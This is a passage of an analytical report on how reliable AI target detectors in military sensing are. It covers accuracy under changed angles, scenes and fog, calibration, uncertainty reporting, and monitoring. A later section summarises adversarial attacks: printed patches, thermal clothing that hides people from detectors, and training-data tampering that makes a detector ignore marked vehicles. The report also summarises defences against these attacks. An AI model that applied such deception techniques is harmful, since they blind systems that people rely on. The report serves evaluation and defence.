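Recent studies change one condition at a time and report the accuracy. The closest to Simpson's case is *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026). Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds a picture of the ground from echoes collected along a flight path, so it works at night and through cloud. Shaya trained a modern image network to tell 40 types of civilian vehicle apart in SAR images taken with the radar pointed 15, 30, 45 or 60 degrees below the horizontal, then tested it at angles missing from its training data. Random guessing would be right 2.5 percent of the time.

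| Gap between the test angle and the nearest training angle | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (networks trained at a single angle) | 83–89% |
| 15 degrees | 57% |
| 30 degrees | 39% |
| 45 degrees | 26% |

The bottom row is close to Simpson's 25 percent. A change of angle could therefore have caused most of the drop he described, although the two tests are too different for the match to prove it.

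Adding angles did not help when the number of training images was fixed. A network trained only at 30 degrees reached 71 percent at 45 degrees, but one trained on the same number of images split between 15 and 30 degrees reached 64 percent. A programme with a limited budget should therefore collect images close to the angle at which it will use the detector.

Accuracy fell even more when the scene changed. A network trained on vehicles on sandstone and bare soil scored 96.8 percent on new images from those scenes, but 22.8 percent in factory, city and woodland scenes. To find out how much the surroundings contributed, Shaya trained one network on images with the vehicle blanked out and another on images with everything blanked out except a square containing the vehicle.

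| What the network could see | Accuracy in familiar scenes | Accuracy in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| The whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| The background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| The vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |

The network could identify most vehicles in familiar scenes without seeing them, because the background differed from one type to another. In new scenes the background misled it. But removing the background recovered only eight points, so most of the loss has some other cause. (The square still contained some ground around the vehicle, which may be part of it.)

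The same shortcut affects MSTAR, a collection of radar images of ten military vehicles that researchers have used as a benchmark for more than 25 years. Networks now score about 99 percent on it. Shaya's network scored 73 percent even when a blank square covered the vehicle and left only a narrow frame of ground visible. A score of 99 percent on MSTAR is therefore weak evidence of how a system would perform on other ground.

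Shaya also simulated a problem armies are likely to have, an image library that shows most vehicles from the relevant angle but lacks that angle for a few. At a 45-degree gap, the network recognised the missing types only 9 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent when it had no images of any type from that angle. It mistook most of them for vehicles it did have images of from that angle. A network could mistake a rare enemy vehicle for a well-photographed one in the same way.

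Weather has a similar effect on cameras. Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, added artificial fog of ten densities to videos of drones filmed from the ground. They tested a YOLO detector trained only on clear images and measured its mean average precision (mAP), which combines precision and recall over all thresholds and also reflects how accurately the boxes are drawn. The detector's score was 96 percent lower in the thickest fog than in clear air. Most of the loss came in light to moderate fog, so a trial that compared only clear air and dense fog would not show where the detector became unreliable.

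The detector failed mainly by missing drones, and its confidence fell as the fog thickened. In one frame, it found the drone at the two lightest fog densities, with a lower score at the second, and missed it at the other eight. That lower score would have given an operator some warning, unlike in the Simpson test. Real fog might do less harm, because the artificial fog was thickest at the centre of the picture, where the camera crews had kept most of the drones.

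Levy Birkental and colleagues trained a second detector on both clear and foggy images. This raised the score by up to 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1 but lowered it by 9.1 percent in clear air, and the detector still failed in the thickest fog. Earlier work they review found similar gains in rain. The best detector in that work lost up to 51 points of mAP, on a 100-point scale, in torrential rain, and one model regained 35 points in severe rain after training on bad weather. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) cites a comparison in which such training generally worked better than cleaning up the images before detection.

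Accuracy on thermal video can also drop in new scenes. Levy Birkental and colleagues report that the best tracking program scored 68 percent on one set of thermal-infrared videos of drones and 36 percent on another, which has smaller drones and busier city backgrounds.

Newer models are only slightly more accurate in difficult conditions, and sometimes less. SARATR-X, a network pretrained on about 180,000 SAR images, scored 16.8 percent in Shaya's new scenes, six points below the ordinary network. In the benchmark's official results, it scored 19.5 percent, three points above the ordinary network. Levy Birkental and colleagues chose an older YOLO because it had beaten later versions in bad weather. They also describe two recent methods designed for haze and fog, which improved on the previous best by 1.5 and 2.1 percent on real images. In these studies, training data from the difficult condition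 helped far more than a newer design.

None of the studies tested a fielded military system, and the researchers chose how severe to make the changes. The studies therefore show that accuracy can fall steeply, but not how often it does in service. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) lists coping with unseen imaging conditions and different sensors as a requirement for target recognition systems. Shaya's tests suggest that the best models are far from meeting that requirement.

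### When a score matches the results

A loss of accuracy is easier to manage if the detector can report it. Many conventional sensors have a built-in test that reports some faults. A radar, for instance, can feed a pulse of known strength into its own receiver and raise an alarm if the output is too weak. Software could similarly test a learned detector by running stored images through it. That would catch a corrupted file or a faulty processor, but the detector could pass every test while flying over terrain unlike anything in the stored images. Detecting unfamiliar terrain requires evidence from the new images or from the detector's outputs on them, and the most obvious evidence is the confidence score.

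Scores are useful for this only if they are calibrated, meaning that they match how often the reports are correct. Engineers check calibration by grouping reports with similar scores and counting how many in each group are correct. The figures below are invented. They cover 200 reports at each of two sites, with the same scores at both.

| Average score in the group | Reports | Correct at the test range | Correct at a new site |
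|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 94 | 60 |
| 0.75 | 60 | 46 | 27 |
| 0.55 | 40 | 21 | 12 |
| All reports: 0.81 | 200 | 161 (80.5%) | 99 (49.5%) |

At the test range, the scores predict 95, 45 and 22 correct reports in the three groups, and the actual number differs by one in each group. Adding up the differences and dividing by 200 gives a calibration error of 1.5 percentage points. At the new site, the differences are 35, 18 and 10, so the error is 31.5 points. An operator would see the same scores at both sites and could not tell that accuracy had fallen. If the 90 percent in the Simpson test was an average score, the error there was about 65 points.

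Developers who have images from the new site labelled with the correct answers can adjust the scores, for example by replacing 0.95 with 0.60. The adjusted scores better match how often reports are correct, but they don't help the detector find more targets. A well-calibrated detector can also be inaccurate. If half of a detector's reports are correct and it gives every report a score of 0.5, it is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help anyone choose between reports. Calibration also doesn't measure how many targets the detector misses, because missed targets have no score.

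### Declining to answer

Novelty detectors test directly for unfamiliar inputs. In one common design, the network converts each training image into a list of numbers, called features, which the detector stores. The detector then measures how far a new image's features are from the nearest stored ones and raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold.

Suppose the alarm catches 80 percent of unfamiliar images but also sounds for 5 percent of familiar ones, and one image in 100 is unfamiliar. In 10,000 images, it will sound correctly 80 times and falsely 495 times, so only 14 percent of the alarms will be correct. The alarm's errors also depend on which features it uses. Shaya's network took much of its information from the ground, so an alarm based on the same features might sound when a familiar truck appears on new ground and miss a new truck if the ground is familiar.

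The system can also abstain, giving no answer when its confidence is too low. With a limit of 0.9, the detector in the calibration table would report only its highest-confidence group. At the test range, 94 percent of those reports are correct, but the operator loses 67 of the 161 correct reports. At the new site, only 60 percent of the reports above the same limit are correct. The developer chose the limit using data from the test range, so it controls errors only in similar data.

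Conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible labels instead of one, comes with a mathematical guarantee. A developer who wants the set to contain the true label at least 90 percent of the time can proceed as follows:

1. Collect 99 labelled images that the network did not train on.
2. For each image, record the probability that the network gave to the true label.
3. Sort these probabilities from highest to lowest and take the 90th. Suppose it is 0.20.
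4. For each new image, return every label to which the network gives a probability of at least 0.20.

If the network gives a new image probabilities of 0.55 for “tank”, 0.30 for “truck” and 0.15 for “bus”, the set is “tank or truck”. The guarantee holds because, if the new image comes from the same population as the other 99, the probability given to its true label is equally likely to hold any of the 100 ranks. That probability therefore has at least a 90 percent chance of being among the top 90, in which case the set includes the true label.

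Statisticians call this assumption exchangeability, meaning that the order in which the 100 images arrive carries no information. It holds for independent draws from one population, but not when the system moves from a clear desert to a foggy valley, because the new images come last and are harder to classify. If the network gives the true label a score below 0.20 in 40 percent of the foggy images, the sets for those images contain the true label only 60 percent of the time, while the software still reports a 90 percent guarantee.

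The guarantee is also an average over all images. If 5 percent of the images show fog, the sets could omit the true label in every foggy image and still reach 90 percent overall, as long as they contained it in about 95 percent of the rest.

Patel and Jung review several ways to restore the guarantee. Developers can calibrate separately for fog, but a guarantee of 99.9 percent requires at least 999 foggy images. With fewer, the procedure has to return every possible label. Developers can also give foggy images six times the weight if fog is six times as common in service as in the calibration images. To do this, they must know the mix of conditions in service, and weighting can't make up for a condition missing from the calibration images.

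### Estimating accuracy without labels

The average score in the calibration table could serve as an estimate of accuracy, since calculating it doesn't require knowing what was really there. It would have been right at the test range and 31.5 points too high at the new site. In *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) look for an estimate that still works after conditions change.

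Their idea is to use the proportions of targets and clutter. If half of all echoes come from targets and the detector labels only 20 percent of them as targets, at least 30 percent of its answers must be wrong, however confident it is. The method has three steps:

1. Take the detector's output for each new echo, and a set of labels in the same proportions as the training data.
2. Pair each output with one label so that the total disagreement is as small as possible. An output of 0.95 for “target” has a disagreement of 0.05 with the label “target” and 0.95 with the label “clutter”.
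3. Average the disagreements. The result is the estimated error rate.

Suppose half the training echoes were targets. In a rough sea, the detector gives two of ten new echoes a target probability of 0.95 and the other eight 0.05. Average confidence is 95 percent, so the simple method estimates an error rate of 5 percent. The pairing method must label five echoes as targets to match the training data, so it labels the two at 0.95 and three of those at 0.05. The disagreements between the labels and the probabilities add up to 3.2, for an estimated error rate of 32 percent. If there really were five targets and the detector missed three, the true rate is 30 percent.

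A second version limits the influence of extreme outputs. It sets a threshold using earlier labelled data, where the error rate is known, and takes the share of disagreements above that threshold as the estimate. With a threshold of 0.5, the estimate in this example would be exactly 30 percent.

Zang and colleagues tested both versions on recordings from a coastal radar at Yantai, China. The recordings were made over three days in November 2022, in seas ranging from small waves to rough water. The targets were two steel buoys, passing cargo ships and a simulated target added to the data. They trained eight detectors, each on a single recording, and estimated each one's error rate on the other 70 recordings. The table shows the average gap between the estimated and true error rates, weighting low and high error rates equally so that easy recordings don't dominate the average.

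| Method | Target or clutter | Five classes |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 32.2 points | 38.3 points |
| Confidence threshold set on earlier data | 27.1 points | 31.8 points |
| Pairing with training proportions | 3.8 points | 9.5 points |
| Pairing with a threshold | 2.2 points | 6.2 points |

The improvement was large, and it was greatest where the detector had become very inaccurate and a warning would matter most. But the method assumes the proportions of targets and clutter stay roughly the same. Three versions of the ten-echo example show why this assumption matters.

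| What is really there | True error rate | Average confidence | Pairing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five targets, and the detector reports two of them | 30% | 5% | 32% |
| Two targets, and the detector reports both | 0% | 5% | 32% |
| Five targets, and the detector reports two of them plus three patches of clutter | 60% | 5% | 5% |

The detector's outputs are identical in the first two rows, so no calculation based on outputs alone could distinguish a failing detector from a sea with few targets. In the third row, false alarms offset the missed targets, so the proportions look normal. Zang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not detect errors that leave the proportions unchanged. Stable proportions are a reasonable assumption for one radar watching one stretch of coast for three days, but much less so in a war, where the number of targets may change by the hour. The estimate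 would still be useful as a warning that engineers should collect and label new data.

### Carrying a limit into new conditions

Patel and Jung instead start from a requirement that their lidar detector keep wrong detections below a limit. They test whether a setting that meets this requirement in one condition, such as near distance, also meets it in another, such as far distance. Unlike Zang and colleagues, they need labelled data from both conditions.

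1. Four networks, trained from different random starting values, examine each lidar frame. At least three must agree before the system counts a detection. It then measures uncertainty by how far their boxes differ, or by how low their average confidence is.
2. At near distance, the testers try a series of uncertainty thresholds, starting with the strictest. They keep loosening the threshold as long as a statistical test shows that the share of wrong detections among those accepted is below the limit. They select the last threshold that passes before the first failure.
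3. They apply this threshold unchanged at far distance and calculate a 95 percent confidence interval for the share of wrong detections there.
4. If the whole interval is below the limit, the target applies at far distance. If the whole interval is above it, the target does not apply. Otherwise the test cannot decide.

For example, if the limit is 10 percent, an interval of 4 to 8 percent passes, one of 12 to 18 percent fails, and one of 7 to 14 percent is undecided.

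When Patel and Jung counted each frame as an independent trial, thresholds chosen at near distance or in clear weather often failed at far distance or in rain at the 10 percent limit. Thresholds chosen in hard conditions passed in easier ones. The table shows how the detections changed. The last column scores how well uncertainty separates correct from wrong detections, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

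| Change | Share of detections that were wrong before rejection | Separation score |
|---|---|---|
| Near to far, KITTI data | 34% → 76% | 0.92 → 0.85 |
| Near to far, nuScenes data | 19% → 51% | 0.73 → 0.66 |
| Clear to rain, nuScenes data | 33% → 42% | 0.84 → 0.86 |

The separation score did not fall in rain, but the average share of accepted detections that were wrong rose from 9 to 17 percent, because there were more wrong detections to begin with and they were spread differently over the frames. A developer who monitored only the separation score would have missed this increase.

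At the stricter limit of 1 percent, some thresholds passed in the new condition, but they rejected at least 71 percent of the correct detections. A system that reported nothing would also pass, since it would make no wrong reports. Patel and Jung therefore recommend a second limit on missed objects, and a military buyer should insist on one.

Patel and Jung could not confirm any of the failures when they counted whole recordings instead of frames. The results are a good reason to test in rain, but they do not prove that the detector exceeds the limit there. If a proper trial showed a failure, the maker could choose a separate threshold for rain, restrict the system to dry weather, or correct the errors in later software. A separate threshold would require the system to recognise rain, and any mistakes in recognising it would also count towards the limit.

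### A standard for reporting uncertainty

Even a well-measured uncertainty is of little use if it is lost when one system passes its results to another. In the 2023 article *Uncertainty Quantification*, Reed, a US Air Force major, proposes a US military standard to prevent this. The article presents a personal view, not official policy. Each piece of information in a digital system would carry a tag stating its uncertainty, measured where possible and statistically estimated elsewhere. The standard would apply to conventional equipment as well as learned models, including the device that reads fault codes on an F-16.

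Systems further along would combine the tags. For independent errors, the standard formula is

u(y)² = (∂f/∂x₁)² · u₁² + (∂f/∂x₂)² · u₂² + …

where y is a result calculated from the inputs x₁, x₂ and so on by a function f, and each u is an uncertainty. If a drone knows its own position along a line to within 3 metres and its distance to a target on that line to within 4, it knows the target's position to within 5 metres. If both errors had the same cause and always pointed the same way, the answer would be 7 metres, so the tags would also have to record which errors are related.

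Commanders could then set rules in advance. In Reed's example, software matches infrared sensor data to objects in space. If a match is more than 95 percent certain, the software updates the official catalogue automatically. If the match is 75 to 95 percent certain, the software looks for a match in signals intelligence or sends the case to a person.

Under these rules, reports tagged with the 90 percent confidence from the Simpson test would have gone to a second source or a person for checking, which might have caught many of the errors. With a tag of 96 percent, the same wrong reports would have gone straight into the catalogue. Requiring a confidence figure does not make it correct, so a learned detector's tag would be more useful if it also stated where and when someone last checked the calibration. A commander could then see, for example, that a 95 percent figure came from summer images.

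Reed acknowledges several difficulties. Many of the uncertainties are expensive to measure, and developers estimate them in many different ways. Combining them for a whole campaign could take too much computing power, or produce a total too large to be useful to a commander. People also misread probabilities, even correct ones. Reed argues that the tags would still show which input contributes most of the uncertainty. That is a good reason to keep them, because the commander would know where another look would help most.

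### What monitoring can measure

Official guidance calls for monitoring after fielding, but measuring accuracy requires knowing what was actually there, and in military use nobody may ever find out. Levy Birkental and colleagues recall the drone sightings that closed London's Gatwick airport for 36 hours. Reports said that fog and light rain had made the cameras less effective and the police could not confirm whether a drone was still there, so nobody could have scored a detector's output from those hours as right or wrong.

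Even without ground truth, a monitoring team can record the weather, distances and terrain in the images and compare them with the test conditions. Dong and colleagues want the key parameters of their reliability estimate monitored and updated in service. If fog becomes more common, for example, the team can give the foggy trials more weight and recalculate the detection probability. The team can also watch for changes in the number of reports, their scores and the mix of classes. A sudden drop in reports may mean the detector has stopped working or the enemy has left, so someone has to investigate.

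People learn a detector's precision by checking its reports. The disposal team on the airfield finds out whether each mark on its map is correct, but an army that checks only the convenient cases learns much less. Suppose it checks 200 of 1,000 reports, mostly those near its own troops, and finds that 190 are correct. The precision for all 1,000 reports could be anywhere from 19 to 99 percent, depending on how many of the other 800 are correct. If the army had picked the 200 at random, the same result would put precision between about 91 and 98 percent.

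Missed targets are harder to count, but analysts can search a random sample of the images that the detector discarded. If they search 300 and find no target, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of the discarded images contain one. With 100,000 discarded images, the detector could still have missed nearly 1,000 targets. If it found 500 targets, its detection probability could be as low as about one third. To show with the same confidence that it missed no more than 26, for a detection probability of at least 95 percent, the analysts would have to search about 11,000 discarded images and find no target.

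The army can check the detector more easily on its own vehicles, because it already knows where they are. If the detector finds them on 59 separate passes without a miss, the unit can be 95 percent confident that the detection probability is at least 95 percent for those vehicles in that terrain and weather. The figure is probably lower for enemy vehicles, whose crews hide them more carefully, but this check does not measure the difference.

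## Can an opponent cause the errors?

An error rate measured in testing applies in service only if each condition occurs about as often as it did in the test, and an opponent has an incentive to change those frequencies. Suppose a detector finds trucks in 999 of 1,000 paint schemes and always misses the remaining one. If all the schemes are equally common, its detection probability is 99.9 percent. If an opponent learns which scheme it misses and paints every truck that way, the same detector finds none of them.

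Conventional sensors have the same weakness. A pilot who knows where a radar is can approach behind a ridge, and a submarine captain can hide below a layer of water that bends sonar beams away. So engineers have had decades to work out how a specification can account for an enemy.

### Jamming, chaff and decoys

A jammer is a transmitter that fills a radar receiver with noise. Chaff is a cloud of thin metal-coated strips whose echoes hide an aircraft or look like one. Armies also set out inflatable tanks as decoys, fire flares to draw away heat-seeking missiles, and cover vehicles with nets that break up their outline and mask their heat.

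Noise jamming is the easiest of these to write into a specification, because it behaves like extra receiver noise. An echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, but the jammer's signal travels only one way and weakens with the square. For a jammer on board the target, the ratio of echo to jamming is therefore

S/J = k / (P · R²)

where P is the jammer's power, R is the distance, and k depends on the radar and the aircraft. The radar in the earlier example detects an aircraft 95 percent of the time at 52 kilometres. Suppose a certain jammer cuts that distance to 20 kilometres. If the radar raises its threshold to keep false alarms at one in a million, stronger jammers have these effects:

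| Jammer power | Range for 95% detection | Detection probability at 20 km |
|---|---|---|
| No jammer | 52 km | 99.9% |
| Original power | 20 km | 95% |
| Twice the power | 14 km | 90% |
| Four times | 10 km | 82% |
| Ten times | 6 km | 61% |

A radar buyer can require 95 percent detection at 52 kilometres without jamming, and at 20 kilometres against a jammer of a stated power and frequency band. Testers can then fly such a jammer against the radar, and engineers can calculate what a stronger one would do.

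Other deceptions are harder to quantify. Some jammers record the radar's pulse and send back false echoes, and their effect depends more on how convincing the echoes are than on how strong they are. A specification can list the types of decoys and camouflage to use in the trial, but the enemy may build a type that isn't listed.

### Deceiving a learned detector

All these methods also work against the cameras and radars that supply a learned detector with data. The software adds further openings.

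An opponent may display a pattern that changes the detector's output. The detector computes its score from the pixels, so someone with a copy of the model can use a computer to find a pattern that lowers the score. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues tested this kind of attack on a simple classifier of everyday photographs in a 2022 RAND report, *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*. The classifier's accuracy fell from 73 percent to 8 percent when the attacker knew everything about the model, and to 18 percent when the attacker knew neither its design nor its training data. But these attacks altered image files directly, which an enemy in the field can seldom do.

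An opponent can design camouflage unlike anything in the training data without having a copy of the model. He only has to guess what the developers left out, and he can try several disguises if he has some way of learning which ones worked.

Long before a battle, someone who can alter the training data may train the detector to ignore any vehicle with a particular mark. The detector would then score normally in every test that did not include the mark. *AutoDetect* (2025), which presents a method for finding such tampering in military applications, leaves open whether the threat is realistic.

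An intruder with that kind of access can also use ordinary cyber attacks on the AI part of a system. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) describes these as often more practical than mathematical attacks. Physical patterns matter because they require no access to the defender's network.

### Printed patterns seen from above

For *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022), Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues used a drone to film a Jeep in the Californian desert, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 metres). They placed printed patterns on the Jeep and along its route. In computer tests, one such pattern had cut a detector's mean average precision from 71 to 2 percent. In the desert footage, they found no frame in which the patterns worked as intended.

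The RAND report, which appears to describe the same filming, gives a milder account. Below about 100 feet, the patterns disturbed the boxes the software drew, so it marked the Jeep as two objects. The two accounts are compatible, since an analyst can still see from a badly drawn box that something is there. Hartnett and colleagues suspect that the patterns failed because of changes in scale. In one computer example, shrinking the pattern by about a tenth removed its effect.

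Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, had more success with three real cars filmed from 40 to 60 metres. On the computer, their patterns cut mean average precision from 56 percent to between 6 and 11 percent. Outdoors, the detector kept 20 to 75 percent of its usual confidence. A car that normally scored 0.95 would therefore score between 0.19, which a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would miss, and 0.71, which it would report. The kind of pattern that lowered confidence most on the computer was the less effective kind outdoors. The attackers also had a complete copy of the detector, YOLOv3, which is now several generations old.

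*Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) reports a test of printed decals on scale-model vehicles, photographed at distances equivalent to those in its simulated flights. The detector lost none of the vehicles in 21 photographs, so the zero-failure formula gives an upper bound of 13.3 percent on the decals' success rate, at 95 percent confidence. The photographs show only seven separate poses, however, and counting each pose as one trial raises the bound to about 35 percent.

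Shrestha and colleagues also explain why results from simulation can mislead. In simulation, a decal fitted to each image hid the vehicle from a segmentation model, which labels every pixel, in all 24 images they tried. A single printable decal that had to work on all 24 succeeded in 42 percent. Height mattered even more. When the camera looked almost straight down, the success rate fell from 69 percent at 19 to 30 metres to 4 percent at 50 to 63 metres. The decals did little against detectors, and an ordinary decal of the same size accounted for between half and nine-tenths of the failures. Without that comparison, the effect of any large decal would have been attributed to the pattern.

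### Thermal cameras at close range

The strongest physical result comes from a test on the ground. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) tested a YOLO detector on 6,000 images from 100 videos of eight volunteers in three kinds of clothing, filmed by a thermal camera three to seven metres away.

| Clothing | Person missed indoors | Person missed outdoors |
|---|---|---|
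| Ordinary | 7% | 8% |
| Randomly arranged pattern | 27% | 23% |
| Pattern designed against the detector | 80% | 77% |

In the middle row, clothing that merely looked strange in infrared roughly tripled the misses. That result matters as much as the last row's, because an enemy could get the same effect without knowing anything about the model.

The designed pattern worked from every direction at up to eight metres, but quickly lost its effect beyond that. Six other detectors missed the wearer in 19 to 50 percent of images. A second garment, designed against more than one detector, raised the miss rate to between 57 and 68 percent. Switching to a different model therefore helps, but a buyer cannot rely on it.

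A drone flying at 15 metres per second covers eight metres in about half a second, and by then it has usually found its target. But the attack's range depends on how many pixels the person fills, so a camera with ten times the magnification might be affected at 80 metres. Attacks on ordinary cameras also weaken with distance. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), average precision recovered from 60 to 85 percent as the camera moved back to nine metres. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports the strongest effect at 1 to 1.5 metres.

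Some printed patterns barely work. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) found that patterns which lowered one detector's confidence from 0.96 to 0.55 on a computer lowered it only to 0.88 when printed.

Zhang and colleagues estimate that even if a pattern worked in 99 percent of video frames, the software would identify a moving vehicle once every 3.3 seconds, often enough to track it. But this estimate treats the frames as independent. A pattern that works whenever the drone is low and directly overhead could hide the vehicle for as long as the drone stays there.

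In March 2025, DARPA (2025), the Pentagon's research agency, told prospective bidders that attacks of this kind “have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings”. In the same briefing, it described the operational security risks of AI-enabled battlefield systems as unknown. The published tests support both statements. They suggest that a printed pattern is unlikely to hide a truck from a distant aircraft, but they leave much more doubt about small drones at close range.

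### Defences and their cost

The simplest defence is to train the detector on examples of the attack. This worked well in a RAND simulation of radar images. Metal reflectors on the vehicles cut mean average precision from 57 to 32 percent, although reflectors scattered at random had no effect. Retraining with the reflectors present restored precision to 56 percent. Retraining did little against the thermal clothing. In a computer test, the detector still missed 75 percent of wearers, down from 86 percent. The researchers kept altered images to a tenth of the training set because a larger share cut average precision on ordinary images by more than 10 percent.

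The difference is plausible. A reflector is one known object with a predictable echo, whereas clothing patterns can vary endlessly.

Developers can also process each image before the detector receives it. Zhang and colleagues scrambled the pixels, which made attacks much less effective but lowered accuracy by 20 percent on simple photographs that had not been attacked. Other programs look for suspicious patterns and erase them. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* found that one of these programs tended to mistake people for suspicious patterns, which is a serious fault in a system meant to find people.

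Cross-checking with other sensors avoids this loss. *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness* (2025) compared a camera's ship detections with radar and with AIS, the signal by which ships broadcast their identity and position. The system gave zero confidence to the contacts that the attack produced, and the camera model's ordinary accuracy did not change, whereas adversarial training lowered it slightly. Much of the protection probably came from discounting contacts that had no radar or AIS match. A system that does this could also discount a real boat that is too small for the radar and broadcasts nothing, and a hostile boat would probably approach that way.

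DARPA has paid for shared tools to test such defences through its GARD programme (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception), which dealt with attacks that required less and less knowledge of the model. According to DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, the programme's public output includes a testbed for repeatable evaluations, a software toolbox, sample defences and a set of photographs of physical patterns. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that GARD was due to wind down in fiscal 2024 and that some of its tools had gone to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. A later programme, SABER, is meant to test whether specialist teams that combine physical, cyber and electronic attacks can assess battlefield systems better than ordinary testers.

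### How far the comparison with jamming holds

Zhang and colleagues compare attacks on AI with the radio and radar contest of the Second World War, in which each side kept defeating the other's equipment. The outcome depended on how quickly a force noticed that a device no longer worked, withdrew it and issued a replacement. On this view, a detector that an enemy can sometimes deceive is still worth having, as radar was. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend response teams for AI systems.

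The comparison with jamming describes the contest well, but it doesn't help set a numerical requirement. A jammer's power roughly determines how far it reduces a radar's range, but no such quantity exists for an adversarial pattern. In *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors* (2025), plain noise had a negligible effect on a detector that finds drones by their radio signals, while a crafted signal made it miss the chosen drone. A specification that stated only the power of the interference would not have distinguished between the two. In this respect, learned detectors are more like a radar facing false echoes than one facing noise.

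Jamming is also easier to notice. Noise raises the background on the radar screen, so the crew knows that something is wrong even when it cannot see the aircraft. A vehicle that a detector misses because of its paint leaves no such trace, so operators are less likely to notice the problem and respond quickly.

Sources disagree about how easily a model can be fixed. Zhang and colleagues say that updating a model against a specific known attack is often trivial, but CSET warns that developers often cannot patch machine-learning vulnerabilities as they would ordinary software. The radar reflectors and the thermal clothing each illustrate one of these views. Until the model is corrected, a disguise that works on one drone may work on every drone with the same model.

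### Stating a target against an opponent

The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) recommends that Air Force testers attack the AI component during trials, but accepts that they cannot test every vulnerability. A requirement therefore has to specify which opponent the testers will play. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026), a study of detecting uncrewed boats, gives an example of such a specification. Its detectors find 91 to 96 percent of undisguised boats. The study defines two attackers, one who prints a pattern for the hull and one who disguises the whole hull and chooses how the boat approaches. It also specifies which detectors the attacker could study and which one he could not.

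A hypothetical requirement for trucks might read: "At one fixed threshold, the system shall report at least 95 percent of undisguised trucks at 500 to 2,000 metres in daylight. It shall report at least 80 percent of trucks disguised by an independent team that has a copy of the model, four weeks, and materials that a field unit could carry. Both figures shall be shown at 95 percent confidence, with no more than one false alarm per ten square kilometres." If no trial fails, testers need 59 independent trials with undisguised trucks and 14 with disguised ones to show the two detection rates. The team should choose its best disguise in separate trials beforehand. Testers should also include trucks with a plain covering of the same size, to measure how much of any drop in detection comes from the disguise's design rather than from covering the truck.

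The 95 percent confidence in the disguised trials accounts only for chance variation in trials against that team's disguise. An enemy may devise a better disguise, and more trials with the same one would not show how the model would perform against it. The buyer can reduce this risk by hiring a new team every year and by setting a deadline for the maker to supply a corrected model once a disguise succeeds. For tampering, which trials may not reveal, the contract would instead have to require records of who supplied and labelled each training image.

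## How the systems compare with people, and what human checking adds

A third view of reliability holds that the right benchmark is present human practice, not a fixed percentage, because a detector that falls short of a 95 percent target may still make fewer mistakes than the people who do the job now. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense and vice-chairman of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, is the best-known advocate of this view. In January 2021 he said that he expected autonomous weapons to make fewer mistakes than people do in battle (Dastin and Dave, *U.S. commission cites 'moral imperative' to explore AI weapons*, 2021). He added, "It is a moral imperative to at least pursue this hypothesis" (Hot Air, *U.S. has "moral imperative" to develop AI weapons, says panel*, 2021). Testing the hypothesis requires error rates for both people and machines.

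### How often people misidentify targets

Work's evidence is in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. It cites an analysis of operations in Afghanistan in which misidentified targets accounted for about half of all civilian casualties caused by US forces. Human operators made most of those mistakes. The analysis is probably a 2018 study by CNA, a research organisation that analyses US military operations, because the wording is almost identical. Lawfare reports that the study covered more than 2,000 incidents, but gives the result as half of all incidents rather than half of all casualties.

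CNA describes several of the mistakes. In May 2011, soldiers in Kunar province who had been attacked every day for a week saw what looked like a group digging on a nearby ridge, one of them with a weapon. They were girls cutting grass with sickles, and the attack on them killed one and wounded four. In Uruzgan province in 2010, a drone crew followed three vehicles that it took for an enemy force. Imagery analysts watching the same video had noticed children, but the troops who ordered the attack never heard about them. The attack caused 23 civilian casualties.

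A good detector might have recognised the sickles. In Uruzgan, people had already seen the children, so a detector would have helped only if its report had reached the troops directly.

The figure of one half is a share of casualties, not an error rate. To calculate a false-alarm probability for soldiers, analysts would also need to know how many civilians the soldiers looked at and correctly left alone. Suppose soldiers wrongly attacked 50 groups of civilians. If they had examined 5,000 such groups, their false-alarm probability was 1 percent, and a detector with a false-alarm probability of 0.1 percent would be ten times better. If they had examined 500,000, their probability was 0.01 percent, and the same detector would be ten times worse.

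About half of the civilian casualties would have occurred even with perfect identification. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2021), which draws on several thousand incidents, distinguishes two types of misidentification from three types of collateral damage, in which an attack on a valid target also harms civilians.

CNA states the benchmark most precisely. It wants governments to compare the rate of mistaken attacks by autonomous weapons with the rate for other weapons. It suggests that if autonomous weapons have the lower rate, using them might count as one of the precautions the law requires.

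The human error rate can change, however. From 2009, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan studied normal civilian activity before operations and moved some decisions to earlier, calmer stages of planning. CNA finds that these and similar measures reduced civilian casualties with no apparent loss of mission effectiveness. A buyer should therefore compare a detector with well-trained people who follow good procedures, since better procedures may be cheaper than a new detector.

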